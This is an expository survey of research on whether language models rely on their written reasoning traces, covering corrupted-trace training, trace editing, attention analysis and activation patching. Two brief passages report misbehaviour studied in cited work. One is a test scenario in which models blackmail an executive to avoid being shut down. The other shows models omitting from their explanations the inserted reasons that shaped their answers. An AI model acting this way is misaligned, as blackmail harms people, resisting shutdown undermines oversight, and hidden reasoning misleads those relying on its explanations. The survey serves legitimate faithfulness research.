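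A statistical test on the students trained on incorrect traces also showed no significant link between correct traces and correct answers. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the two are independent, which is too strong. Failing to detect a link doesn't prove that there is none, and for Llama the test statistic was 2.93, not far below the significance threshold of 3.84.

They also asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace, 25 per kind. DeepSeek-R1's traces scored lowest for interpretability, at 3.4 out of 5, and scored 4.6 out of 5 for mental effort and frustration. The short rule-based traces scored about 4.8 for interpretability. The order was roughly reversed for accuracy. R1's traces produced the most accurate students in most cases, and the rule-based traces produced the least accurate. R1's traces contain far more working, which tires readers but gives a student more to learn from,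 so the result doesn't mean that obscurity itself helps.

### Wrong digits and steps out of order

Long maths traces allow more kinds of damage. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks:

| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
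| Intact | 66.3% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. But in the digit experiments, students trained on wrong traces may have learned to write mostly correct ones. Suppose 70% of digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9. At any position, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus 7% by chance), and each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student that learns these odds and picks the most likely digit will write correct arithmetic. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the student can't learn which is correct,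 which would explain the sudden collapse.

Errors that follow a pattern should do more harm, since a student can learn them. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) planted one error in each corrupted GSM8K trace, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried the wrong result through the later steps. As the corrupted share of the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the average pass@2 of a 1-billion-parameter student fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Accuracy fell more slowly when the error was a random number that appeared nowhere in the problem, which fits the explanation based on odds.

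Misra and colleagues also varied the correctness of the trace and the answer separately. Training on correct traces with wrong answers lowered accuracy the most, and training on wrong traces with correct answers lowered it the least. They scored only the final answer, so a student model that had learned to ignore its own correct reasoning got no credit for that reasoning.

Reinforcement learning afterwards nearly erased these differences, bringing students to about 60% however corrupt their first traces had been. Starting from just eight three-line traces with nonsense sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, led to 69.3%. Reinforcement learning with no traces beforehand reached only 35.0%, but with 32 attempts per problem it reached 80.1%, much closer to the results from the other starting points. The first traces apparently taught this model mainly how to lay out a response, and it learned to get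 the sums right later.

A trace with a wrong final answer can still contain many good steps. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on all 1,000 collected traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 43.3% for the 421 that ended correctly. The difference was larger on HMMT 2025, 53.3% against 33.3%. But the unfiltered set was more than twice as big, and filtering removed many long traces on hard problems. Li and colleagues compared sets of equal size and found that traces with wrong answers lowered accuracy by only about three points.

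Whether a model or a person wrote the trace may also matter. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong answers can train a student better than human-written traces, and attributes this to model text being closer to what the student would write itself. Paraphrasing the human traces to resemble model text also helped.

Shuffling whole steps removed the entire benefit of training in Li and colleagues' experiment. One would expect this if students learn to build each step on earlier results, because a shuffled trace often uses a result before deriving it. But shuffling also takes the numbers each step needs out of the text before it, so it is hard to separate the effect of structure from that of content.

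### Maths traces that a program can check

Natural-language traces are hard to grade reliably. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school problems that records which quantities each step needs.

In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and each salt marsh has three more manatees than a manatee has ilea, which makes 21. Each manatee also has 21 salivary glands, the same as the number of manatees in the marsh. The task is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, like a clock with 23 hours, so a manatee has 21 + 18 = 16 organs and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 14.

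The checking program verifies that the arithmetic is correct and that each step uses the right quantities. If a trace adds 18 to the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, the total is still correct because both numbers are 21, but the program marks the trace invalid.

The team trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

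| Training trace | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Taken from another problem | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Clean traces greatly improved accuracy on hard problems, but traces swapped in from other problems had no effect. On a set of problems with up to 15 operations, many of them short, the model with swapped traces answered 82% correctly and the model with no traces answered 88%. The swapped traces therefore did not help and may have hurt. Both models must have solved the short problems inside their forward passes.

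Training on swapped traces worked much better for mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through a grid, using the log of a search algorithm as the trace. Models trained on logs from other mazes did about as well as models trained on the correct logs, and did better on unfamiliar types of maze. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the unfamiliar mazes changed only the layout of a grid of the same size, while harder iGSM problems need more steps in sequence. This agrees with the argument from depth that a trace needs the right content once the chain of steps is too long for the model to complete internally.

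The results with scrambled traces are harder to interpret. The program rejected every trace from these models, yet on 15-operation problems the model with 30% scrambled was right three times as often as the model with no trace. But the program rejects a trace if even one passage is unreadable. The scrambled block keeps all its names and numbers, and the sentences after it are intact. With 10% scrambled, the lost sentences often just copy numbers from the problem, which the model can read again. These results show that a trace can help without being fully valid, but not that a thoroughly wrong derivation would help as much.

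Even the model trained only on clean traces wrote more invalid traces as problems got harder. Among its correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Puduppully and colleagues therefore warn against treating a correct answer as proof of a sound derivation. The model was still much more accurate when its trace was valid. At 23 operations, it answered 94% of problems correctly with a valid trace and 32% with an invalid one.

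The 31.6% comes from 750 traces, and most of them have unremarkable faults:

- 352 did not parse, often because of a slip in notation. In one example, the model wrote a capital U for a quantity it had defined as a small u.
- 377 used a wrong quantity in some step. In 234 of these, the error left the value unchanged, as with the two 21s. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

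Zeros are common in iGSM and every number lies between 0 and 22, so errors cancel more often than they would in ordinary maths, where the equivalent share might well be lower.

In another variation, the training traces calculated every quantity in the problem, including those the question didn't need. Accuracy fell to 86.5% at 15 operations but rose at 23 operations, where two runs scored 68.7% and 67.0%, compared with 58.0% and 47.3% for two runs with clean traces. Perhaps training on longer traces made long test traces more familiar.

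### Shortened traces

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) compared two ways of shortening traces, rewriting and truncation. If length were what made a trace useful, both should do the same damage. Two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each produced about 283,000 traces with correct answers. Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-14B then rewrote these at 8.6% to 21.0% of their original length. The paper also built a truncated set from the Qwen teacher's raw traces by cutting each one off at the length of Ministral's version and attaching the correct answer.

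The results for one student, Qwen3.5-9B trained with LoRA, show the pattern most clearly:

| Training traces | Typical length of the student's reasoning (characters) | Maths | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 4,219 | 94.3% | 75.5% |
| Compressed by Llama | 1,004 | 90.4% | 71.5% |
| Compressed by Ministral | 700 | 88.9% | 69.5% |
| Truncated | 1,668 | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| None | 0 | 31.9% | 65.3% |

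In maths, the student trained on truncated traces scored 28 points lower than the one trained on Ministral's compressed versions, despite writing more than twice as much, so longer output doesn't explain the advantage of compression. Cutting a trace to a tenth of its length keeps the opening and discards most of the calculation, so the student learns to jump from an unfinished start to an answer, whereas a rewritten trace keeps the main steps. In medicine, where recalling facts matters more than calculating, truncation did no worse than compression.

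This contrast mostly disappears in overall accuracy. Ministral's versions beat truncation in four of the seven combinations of student and training method, and lost by one or two points in the three with the most capable students. Llama's slightly longer versions matched or beat truncation in six of the seven. On maths alone, Ministral's versions beat truncation in all seven, by at least 27 points.

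Raw traces gave the highest overall accuracy for every student, with either teacher. This doesn't prove that the discarded text was useful. Every student made one pass through its data, so those given raw traces trained on three to eight times as many tokens. Also, gpt-oss's raw traces were about half as long as Qwen's, yet every student trained on them did at least as well.

Training on long traces can also make a model more likely to reach its output limit. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with LoRA on Qwen's raw traces, reached the limit on 15% of test questions. It scored 45.8% in maths, compared with 58.1% and 54.6% after training on compressed traces.

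The models that compressed the traces also had access to the question and the correct answer, so they could have repaired a derivation instead of just condensing it. A judge model rated 98% of the rewritten traces as consistent with the originals, which suggests that such repairs were rare.

### Learning from a trace and relying on one

As in Boizard and colleagues' experiments, training on traces may help because it improves the student's weights or because the student then writes a trace for each new question. Wadhwa and colleagues' students that answered before writing a trace can only have gained from better weights. In the other experiments, both may contribute, and the student's final accuracy doesn't show how much each does.

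Suppose one student model scores 50% after training on answers alone, and another scores 70% after training on traces. The same 20-point gain could occur whether or not the second student needs its own trace at test time. If it still scores 68% when the experimenter empties its thinking block, nearly all of the gain comes from its weights or its visible solution. If it drops to 40%, it relies heavily on its trace.

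Checking whether the trace is valid doesn't settle this either, because validity concerns how the trace relates to the problem, not how the answer depends on the trace. In the manatee problem, a model that adds the wrong 21 has written an invalid step, but it may still have read that 21 from its trace, in which case a different number there would have changed its answer. Likewise, when an error disappears because the model multiplies by zero, the model may well have read the zero from its trace. Even a scrambled block can store an 18 that a later step uses. The disguised Catalan numbers that Levy and colleagues describe mislead a reader, but every later result depends on them.

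A valid trace also does not show that the student used it. To test this, an experimenter has to alter the trace while the student is answering.

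## Corrupting or cutting the trace and letting the model continue

A direct way to test whether a model uses its written steps is to change one, let the model continue, and see what answer it reaches. Jia and Mu (2026) did this on a large scale in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, building on the added-mistake test of Lanham and colleagues. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

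In one example, a girl has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The original step gives a total of 5 + 3 = 8. In the altered step she buys 7, and the total is 12. The model can then do one of three things:

- **Ignore the error:** "So she has 8 apples total."
- **Correct it:** "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7. So total = 5 + 3 = 8."
- **Follow it:** "She now has 12 apples."

Jia and Mu call a chain "load-bearing" if its errors carry through to the answer and "decorative" if they don't.

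### Harder tasks and different errors

The table gives each model's accuracy on the original questions, then the share of altered chains in which it followed the error. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, such as tracking objects that people swap.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
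| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

The rate rises as accuracy falls for the DeepSeek reasoning model and for Gemma and Llama, which are ordinary chat models. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer comes to depend on its reasoning chain as the task gets harder for the model.

The three datasets also received different errors, however. The GSM8K chains got wrong numbers or operators, while the others got verbal errors, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. To separate difficulty from the type of error, Jia and Mu tried both types on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. These are Gemma's rates of following the error:

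| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty raised the rate for both types of error, but on the hard problems the rates for the two types differed by 46 points. This is hard to reconcile with Jia and Mu's regression, in which difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. The hardest level in that regression contains only numerical errors, so the 612 verbal errors on the same arithmetic problems must have been left out or counted at an easier level. Numerical errors had little effect on hard tasks that are not arithmetic: Gemma followed them 18.9% of the time on true-or-false expressions and 16.2% on counting objects. Difficulty matters, but an error seems to do most harm when later steps need the number it changed.

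The size of the error hardly mattered. Whether Jia and Mu added one to a number or more than doubled it, Gemma followed the error 6% to 9% of the time on GSM8K and 65% to 68% of the time on multistep arithmetic.

Jia and Mu consider the differences between MMLU subjects their cleanest evidence, because all the subjects share the same four-option format and kinds of error. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

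### Wrong answers without following the error

Jia and Mu count every wrong final answer as following the error, but a model that is unsure may change its answer after any disturbance. Suppose Gemma knows the answers to about 15% of the college mathematics questions and guesses the rest. It would then get 36% right, which matches its actual score, and nearly 60% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. If the altered step made it guess again on those questions, about 44% of its previously correct answers would become wrong, regardless of what the error was. The same calculation for high-school psychology gives about 2%.

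Instability could therefore account for much of the difference between subjects. One could measure how much by making a harmless change at the same point, such as a rewording, but all seven kinds of alteration in the study were errors.

The multistep arithmetic results are better evidence that errors carry through to the final answer. In those chains, verbal errors led to wrong answers 18.6% of the time and numerical errors 64.5% of the time. The verbal rate is a rough upper limit on the effect of disturbance alone, so most of the wrong answers after numerical errors must come from the wrong numbers.

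The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people checked 35 of the answers that the scoring rule had marked wrong and found that 14 were correct. In most of these, the software had read a stray letter "A" as the answer. If the same share (40%) of all recorded cases are scoring mistakes, the true rate is about 25%, only slightly above the 22.3% for MMLU. The sample is small, but it casts doubt on the increase from MMLU to BIG-Bench Hard. This fault does not affect the multistep arithmetic results, because those answers are whole numbers.

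### Ignored or checked

When Gemma's final answer was still correct, Jia and Mu had another language model, Claude Haiku, read the continuation and judge whether Gemma had ignored the error or corrected it. Haiku's judgments depended almost entirely on its instructions. Across four versions of the prompt, it classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of these continuations as ignoring the error.

Much of the disagreement concerns silent recoveries, where the model continues correctly without mentioning the error. In one case, the altered step evaluated "not(True)" as True, and Gemma continued with the correct value, False. This counted as a correction under the main prompt, but the human annotators labelled it as ignoring the error. The two annotators agreed on 97.4% of 500 continuations. Their sample included 119 continuations that the study had labelled as corrections, and they judged that 86 of these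 ignored the error.

They agree on how to label the text, but that doesn't establish what the model did. If a model compared the altered step with the question and rejected it without mentioning it, the text would look the same as if the model had never used the step.

Under the main labels, 94.5% of GSM8K continuations fall in the "ignored" category, which Jia and Mu take to mean that Gemma reaches the answer without using the altered chain. That conclusion is too strong, because Gemma could still read the intact steps before the error and write new steps after it. Also, 1,714 of the 2,189 GSM8K alterations swapped an operator, such as a plus for a minus. If the swap left the correct result in place, Gemma could have copied it from the altered step, and the continuation would still count as ignoring the error.

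The study also kept only chains that ended in a correct answer, which left 7,691 chains from 11,390 questions. Altering a chain could therefore only leave the answer correct or make it wrong. Inserting a correct step into a failed chain would instead test whether better reasoning is enough to correct the answer. The filter also removed more questions from the harder datasets, so the remaining chains represent some datasets better than others.

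### The DeepSeek result

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed few errors for a model with such low accuracy. It followed the fewest on MMLU, where it was most accurate, whereas the other two models followed the fewest on GSM8K. Jia and Mu attribute the low rates to reinforcement learning, which they think taught the model to check itself. But DeepSeek trained this model on R1's outputs, without a separate reinforcement learning stage, so it may have learned to check itself from those outputs.

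The errors were also in the visible solution rather than the reasoning trace, because Jia and Mu altered the numbered steps after the thinking block. If the intact trace remained in the context, the model could have read the correct result there. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how the model treats errors in its thinking.

The model's accuracy is suspicious too. It scored 38.5% on GSM8K, while Zhang and colleagues measured 87.9% for the same model. Jia and Mu tried three prompt formats, which all gave between 38% and 44%, and suspect that always picking the most likely token caused the low scores. Whatever the cause, accuracy this far below normal is a poor measure of how hard the questions are for the model.

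Damaging the visible solution can lower accuracy even when the trace is intact. When Fu and colleagues kept R1's thinking but replaced its whole visible solution with random reasoning, accuracy on nine-digit addition fell from 99.6% to 27.8%. R1 had to answer straight after the random steps, whereas the smaller model in Jia and Mu's test could write more steps and repair the damage.

### Errors inside the thinking block

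Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) provide stronger evidence about reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They altered the traces of nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each trace at one of five points, usually changed only the last remaining step, and sampled eight continuations. The changes included a harmless rewording, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a false mathematical fact. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were correct.

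The models nearly always recovered in maths, science and logic. The smallest model recovered least often, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

In one problem, a 14-billion-parameter model had to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is put in front of it. The team inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9 into the model's reasoning. The model responded "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. When the inserted text was a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution, the model noted that its problem was about a two-digit number.

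Two features of the design may make recovery look easier than it is. All the models, including the smallest, had already solved every problem used, so the problems must have been fairly easy for the larger ones. Another language model wrote the "incorrect" steps, and some of them may not have been incorrect. The published example for the two-digit problem gives the new number as 500 plus the original and as 12 less than nine times the original, which is exactly what the problem states.

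Recovery often took a lot of extra text. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by 53% to 665% on average, depending on the model, not counting the paragraph itself. The models were apparently redoing or rechecking some of their work. Because the test lets them write new reasoning after the trace is damaged, their recovery does not show that they could have answered correctly without a trace.

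Von Recum and colleagues treat expressions of doubt, such as "wait", as central to recovery. Doubt normally appeared in about 15% of sentences and became more common after most changes to the trace. Rewording the whole trace up to the cut instead lowered the rate to about 7%, often shortened the rest of the trace, and reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change.

However, adding "Wait" after each change on the logic problems mostly helped models that had been led off topic. Robustness rose by 20.5 points when the change was the start of an unrelated train of thought early in the trace, but by no more than about one point when it was a wrong step. The models recovered from most wrong steps without it, so there was little room for improvement.

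Recovery depended far more on the model that continued the trace than on the model that began it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had a robustness of 65.3% when it continued its own altered traces, while QwQ-32B reached 97.1% on the same traces. Giving the small model the first 30% of QwQ's traces instead of its own raised its robustness by only two points.

### Edits the model would not have made

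A model may treat an inserted sentence as a mistake because it would never have written that sentence itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared handwritten sentences with sentences the model produced when repeatedly sampled at the same point. In one scenario, a model acting as an office assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern barely changed how often the models blackmailed the executive. Sampled sentences of the same kind had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely.

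Handwritten edits can understate how much the reasoning influences a decision. The problem seems less serious in maths, where only 9% of handwritten sentences left the next stretch of reasoning unaffected, compared with 32% of sampled sentences.

After a sentence is deleted, the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the content no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Statements of a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

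A model is also likely to redo a deleted calculation. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that when a model resamples a sentence that carries out a calculation, it usually writes another calculation, while it more often replaces a sentence that states a plan with something else. Deleting a calculation once and letting the model continue therefore rarely tests how well the model performs without it.

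### Supplying part of the trace

A model forced to answer immediately cannot repair or rewrite the trace. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. It supplies the first 10%, 20% and so on of a model's own trace, closes the thinking block, and records the probability of each answer letter on multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

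The models scored between 31% and 42% on GPQA Diamond with no trace, and between 49% and 73% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, the range rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. Accuracy rose fastest over the last 40% of the trace. A conclusion often appears near the end of the trace, so part of this gain may come from copying the answer.

To find out what produced the gain, Ballon and colleagues replaced the trace with other text of the same length:

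| Text supplied before the answer | Change in accuracy from no trace |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
| The model's own trace, with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 points |

Length and style alone don't explain the benefit. Shuffled traces kept some of it, perhaps because they still contain the key terms and repeated mentions of the favoured option.

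Longer reasoning also turned some right answers into wrong ones. On GPQA Diamond, the models got 7% to 11% of the questions right without a trace but wrong with the full one. Their confidence rose as the trace went on, whether their answers were right or wrong.

Qwen3-8B lost accuracy over the final tenth of its traces because of formatting. A LaTeX command for boxing the answer appeared in 27% of the traces and pushed the model towards option A. Testing only the full trace would therefore have underestimated how much the reasoning helped.

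Ballon and colleagues also gave partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer to a second, usually stronger, model. Two things could then happen: the second model could answer correctly, or it could repeat the first model's wrong answer, which they call anchoring. These are the anchoring rates on GPQA Diamond, across pairs of models:

| Share of the wrong trace supplied | Second model answers immediately | Second model continues reasoning |
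|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.5–50.7% | 15.3–33.2% |
| 80% | 50.2–66.1% | 30.1–56.8% |

It is hard to say how much of this the trace caused. Questions that one model gets wrong tend to be difficult, so the second model might have chosen the same wrong option without seeing the trace. The questions also differ from row to row, and those a model still gets wrong after 80% of its reasoning are likely to be harder than those it gets wrong after 20%.

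Comparing across a row is safer, because both columns use the same questions and the same partial traces. On GPQA Diamond, letting the second model continue reduced anchoring by 13 to 32 points and raised the share of correct answers by 17 to 37 points, averaged over the cutting points. So whether a wrong trace appears to determine the answer depends heavily on whether the model is allowed to keep writing after it.

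### Thoughts that change an answer

Inserted thoughts can have very large effects when the question gives the model nothing to check them against. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B on 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." For each request, they chose an item the models almost always included, such as Einstein, and inserted a thought that gave a reason to leave it out. The reason was either mild, such as pseudo-scientific groups misusing Einstein's name, or extreme, such as hatred of humans.

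The study comprised 45,000 generations. The table shows how often the expected item still appeared:

| Model | No inserted thought | Mild reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

This is clear evidence that text in the thinking block can change the output. The result doesn't transfer easily to maths, because these lists have no correct answer. A model that reads a false sum can recalculate it from the question, but nothing in a request for five great scientists contradicts a decision to leave out Einstein. The inserted thought also works more like an instruction than like an intermediate result that later steps need.

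When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models often left out the inserted reason. Depending on the model, they gave it in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases when the reason was extreme and in 14.2% to 70.9% when it was mild. A thought can therefore influence an answer without appearing in the model's later explanation.

### Influence without need

A trace can change a model's answer even when the model does not need a trace to answer. In the apples problem, a model that follows the error and answers 12 has used the altered step, but it could probably add 5 and 3 without writing any steps. Similarly, the models did not need a thought like the inserted one about Einstein to produce their usual list.

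Ballon and colleagues found this on a larger scale. Giving models a trace from another question lowered accuracy by as much as 18 points compared with giving them no trace. The irrelevant trace led the models to wrong answers on questions they could answer without any trace, so a fall in accuracy after corruption can overstate how much a model needs its trace.

A model can also need its reasoning and still recover from an error in it. Suppose a model can't solve a problem without written steps, and an experimenter corrupts one of them. The model redoes the calculation over the next few hundred tokens and gets the right answer. The corruption test shows no effect, although the answer depended on written reasoning. To test whether a model needs its reasoning, the experimenter has to remove the trace and prevent the model from writing a replacement.

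Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tried to measure need and influence separately for single steps. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked for the final result immediately afterwards, and recorded the change in the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well:

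$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|N| + |S|\right)$$

Here $N$ is the change when the earlier steps are intact, which measures whether the step is necessary. $S$ is the change when the earlier steps are altered, which measures whether the step can lead to the answer by itself. Suppose a step double-checks a result. With the earlier steps intact, the model gives its original answer with 90% probability whether or not the check is altered, so $N$ is zero. With the earlier steps altered, the probability is 60% if the check is intact and 10% if it is altered too, so $S$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. The check is unnecessary in the original trace but would influence the answer if the earlier work were wrong.

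Most steps scored very low. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Even in Kimi-K2.6, a very large 2026 model, about a third of the steps on MATH problems scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative.

That label is too strong for many of them, because the score misses steps whose results matter only later. Early in a long calculation, the model can't yet give the final answer whether or not a step is altered, so both probabilities and the score are close to zero, even if every later step depends on that step's result. Many intermediate calculations should therefore score low, and they do make up most of the low-scoring steps.

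Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from a finished trace mostly preserved accuracy, which shows that much of a finished trace is redundant. The finding is weaker evidence that the model could have found the answer without those steps, because the remaining steps may already contain the results.

Testing one sentence at a time can also miss influence that builds up gradually over many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, supplied increasingly long portions of each trace, and let the model continue. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the portions grew longer, usually with no sharp jump at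 any one sentence.

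## Tracking the trace's influence inside the network

Changing the text of a trace can show that the answer responds to it, but not how the information gets from one to the other. With open models, researchers can also examine the network itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, did this for three small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs: R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-1.5B. (This is a Microsoft team, not the one behind AdaptThink.)

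### Accuracy with and without the trace

The team began by comparing normal outputs with outputs after the dummy sentence from the NoThinking experiment. These are the results on MATH-500 when the model always picked its most likely next token:

| Model | With trace | Dummy block |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 94.1% | 77.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 95.4% | 84.8% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 95.6% | 86.8% |

Oddly, the smallest model did best, though a model of the same kind and size scored only 80.6% with its trace in the AdaptThink experiments. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues discarded every problem on which the model gave an unfinished or badly formatted response in either condition. In their main run, which used ordinary sampling, only 355 of the 500 problems remained for R1-Llama-8B. With its trace, that model gave only 373 usable responses within the 10,000-token limit, so it could not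 have scored above 75% on the full set. Without the trace, it gave 465. The trace's real advantage could be much smaller than the table suggests under that limit, but larger with no limit, since the discarded problems were probably the hardest.

Outside maths, the team used WildBench, a set of real user requests, and had GPT-4o score the responses. They grouped the requests into coding and analysis, creative tasks, information seeking, and reasoning and planning. The trace improved scores for nearly all models and groups. The gains were clear for the three small models but marginal overall for the full R1, which may already contain enough knowledge to answer most of these requests directly.

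### The heads that read the trace

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which run the attention mechanism in parallel with different weights. Zhang and colleagues measured which tokens these heads attend to while the model writes its visible solution. Most attention went to the solution's own tokens, but a substantial share went to the trace. Less went to the question, and almost none went to the thinking markers.

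The heads that attended most to the trace were mostly in the middle layers (14 to 22 in R1-Qwen-7B, for example). As the model writes its solution, the attention of these "reasoning-focus heads" moves forward through the trace roughly in step with the solution. Sometimes it follows several parallel paths, which often begin or end at words such as "wait" and may correspond to alternative solutions or checks. A few heads in the earliest layers also gave the trace a lot of attention, but only because the trace is long and they spread their attention almost evenly over all earlier tokens.

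One example shows that attention is weak evidence of what caused a model's output. R1-Qwen-1.5B had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) and give the result as Ar² + Br + C. The answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, but partway through its trace the model wrote "C is 0". At that point, one of the reasoning-focus heads attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model confused the vanished r³ term with the constant. That is plausible, but the head was also attending to the correct value, −24.

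Low attention doesn't prove that a token was unimportant either. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) examines models that count letters and points out that attention from the final answer reflects only the last step of the computation. If the model takes its answer from a total in the trace, it may barely attend at that step to the letters that produced the total.

In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the forward-moving pattern goes with correct answers. Three annotators labelled 200 GSM8K solutions from R1-Llama-8B and agreed on 197. Of the 162 solutions with the pattern, 159 were correct, compared with 12 of the 35 without it. The correlation is strong, but a muddled trace could cause both the scattered attention and the wrong answer.

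Chen and colleagues also tried to encourage the pattern by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. R1-Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.8% to 88.4%, but it also reached 87.5% with an ordinary vector built without any information about attention. They also applied their vector while the model wrote its trace, so better traces may explain some of the gain.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested the causal role of attention heads by disabling them in models that think while counting items in long texts. Disabling enough of the selected heads made the models worse at finding the next item than disabling random heads in the same layers. Zhang and colleagues did not disable their reasoning-focus heads, so it remains unclear how much accuracy depends on them.

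### Copying internal values from one run to another

They did test causation in another way, with activation patching. Patching needs two inputs that are nearly identical but have different answers. In their main example, one question asks whether 5 or 6 is correct for the sides of a pentagon, and the other asks the same about a hexagon:

1. The model answers both questions, writing a trace and a solution for each.
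2. The researchers feed both complete texts through the model and save the internal values at every token and layer.
3. They run the hexagon text again. At one token and one layer, they replace the model's internal values with those from the pentagon run, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. They check whether the model has moved towards answering 5.

They measure the movement with logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. If $D$ is the logit of 5 minus the logit of 6, the effect is

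$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{hexagon}}}{D_{\text{pentagon}} - D_{\text{hexagon}}}$$

A value of 0 means patching had no effect, and 1 means it made the model prefer 5 as strongly as in the pentagon run. Patching the number in the conclusion at the end of the trace had an effect of up to about 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as highly effective in flipping the answer, but an effect of 0.5 is about where a flip would begin. If $D$ is +4 for the pentagon and −4 for the hexagon, an effect of 0.5 produces a tie. If the values are +3 and −5, the model still answers 6. The paper doesn't report what share of the answers changed. Even so, 0.5 is a large effect for one token, given that the question and the rest of the trace were still about a hexagon.

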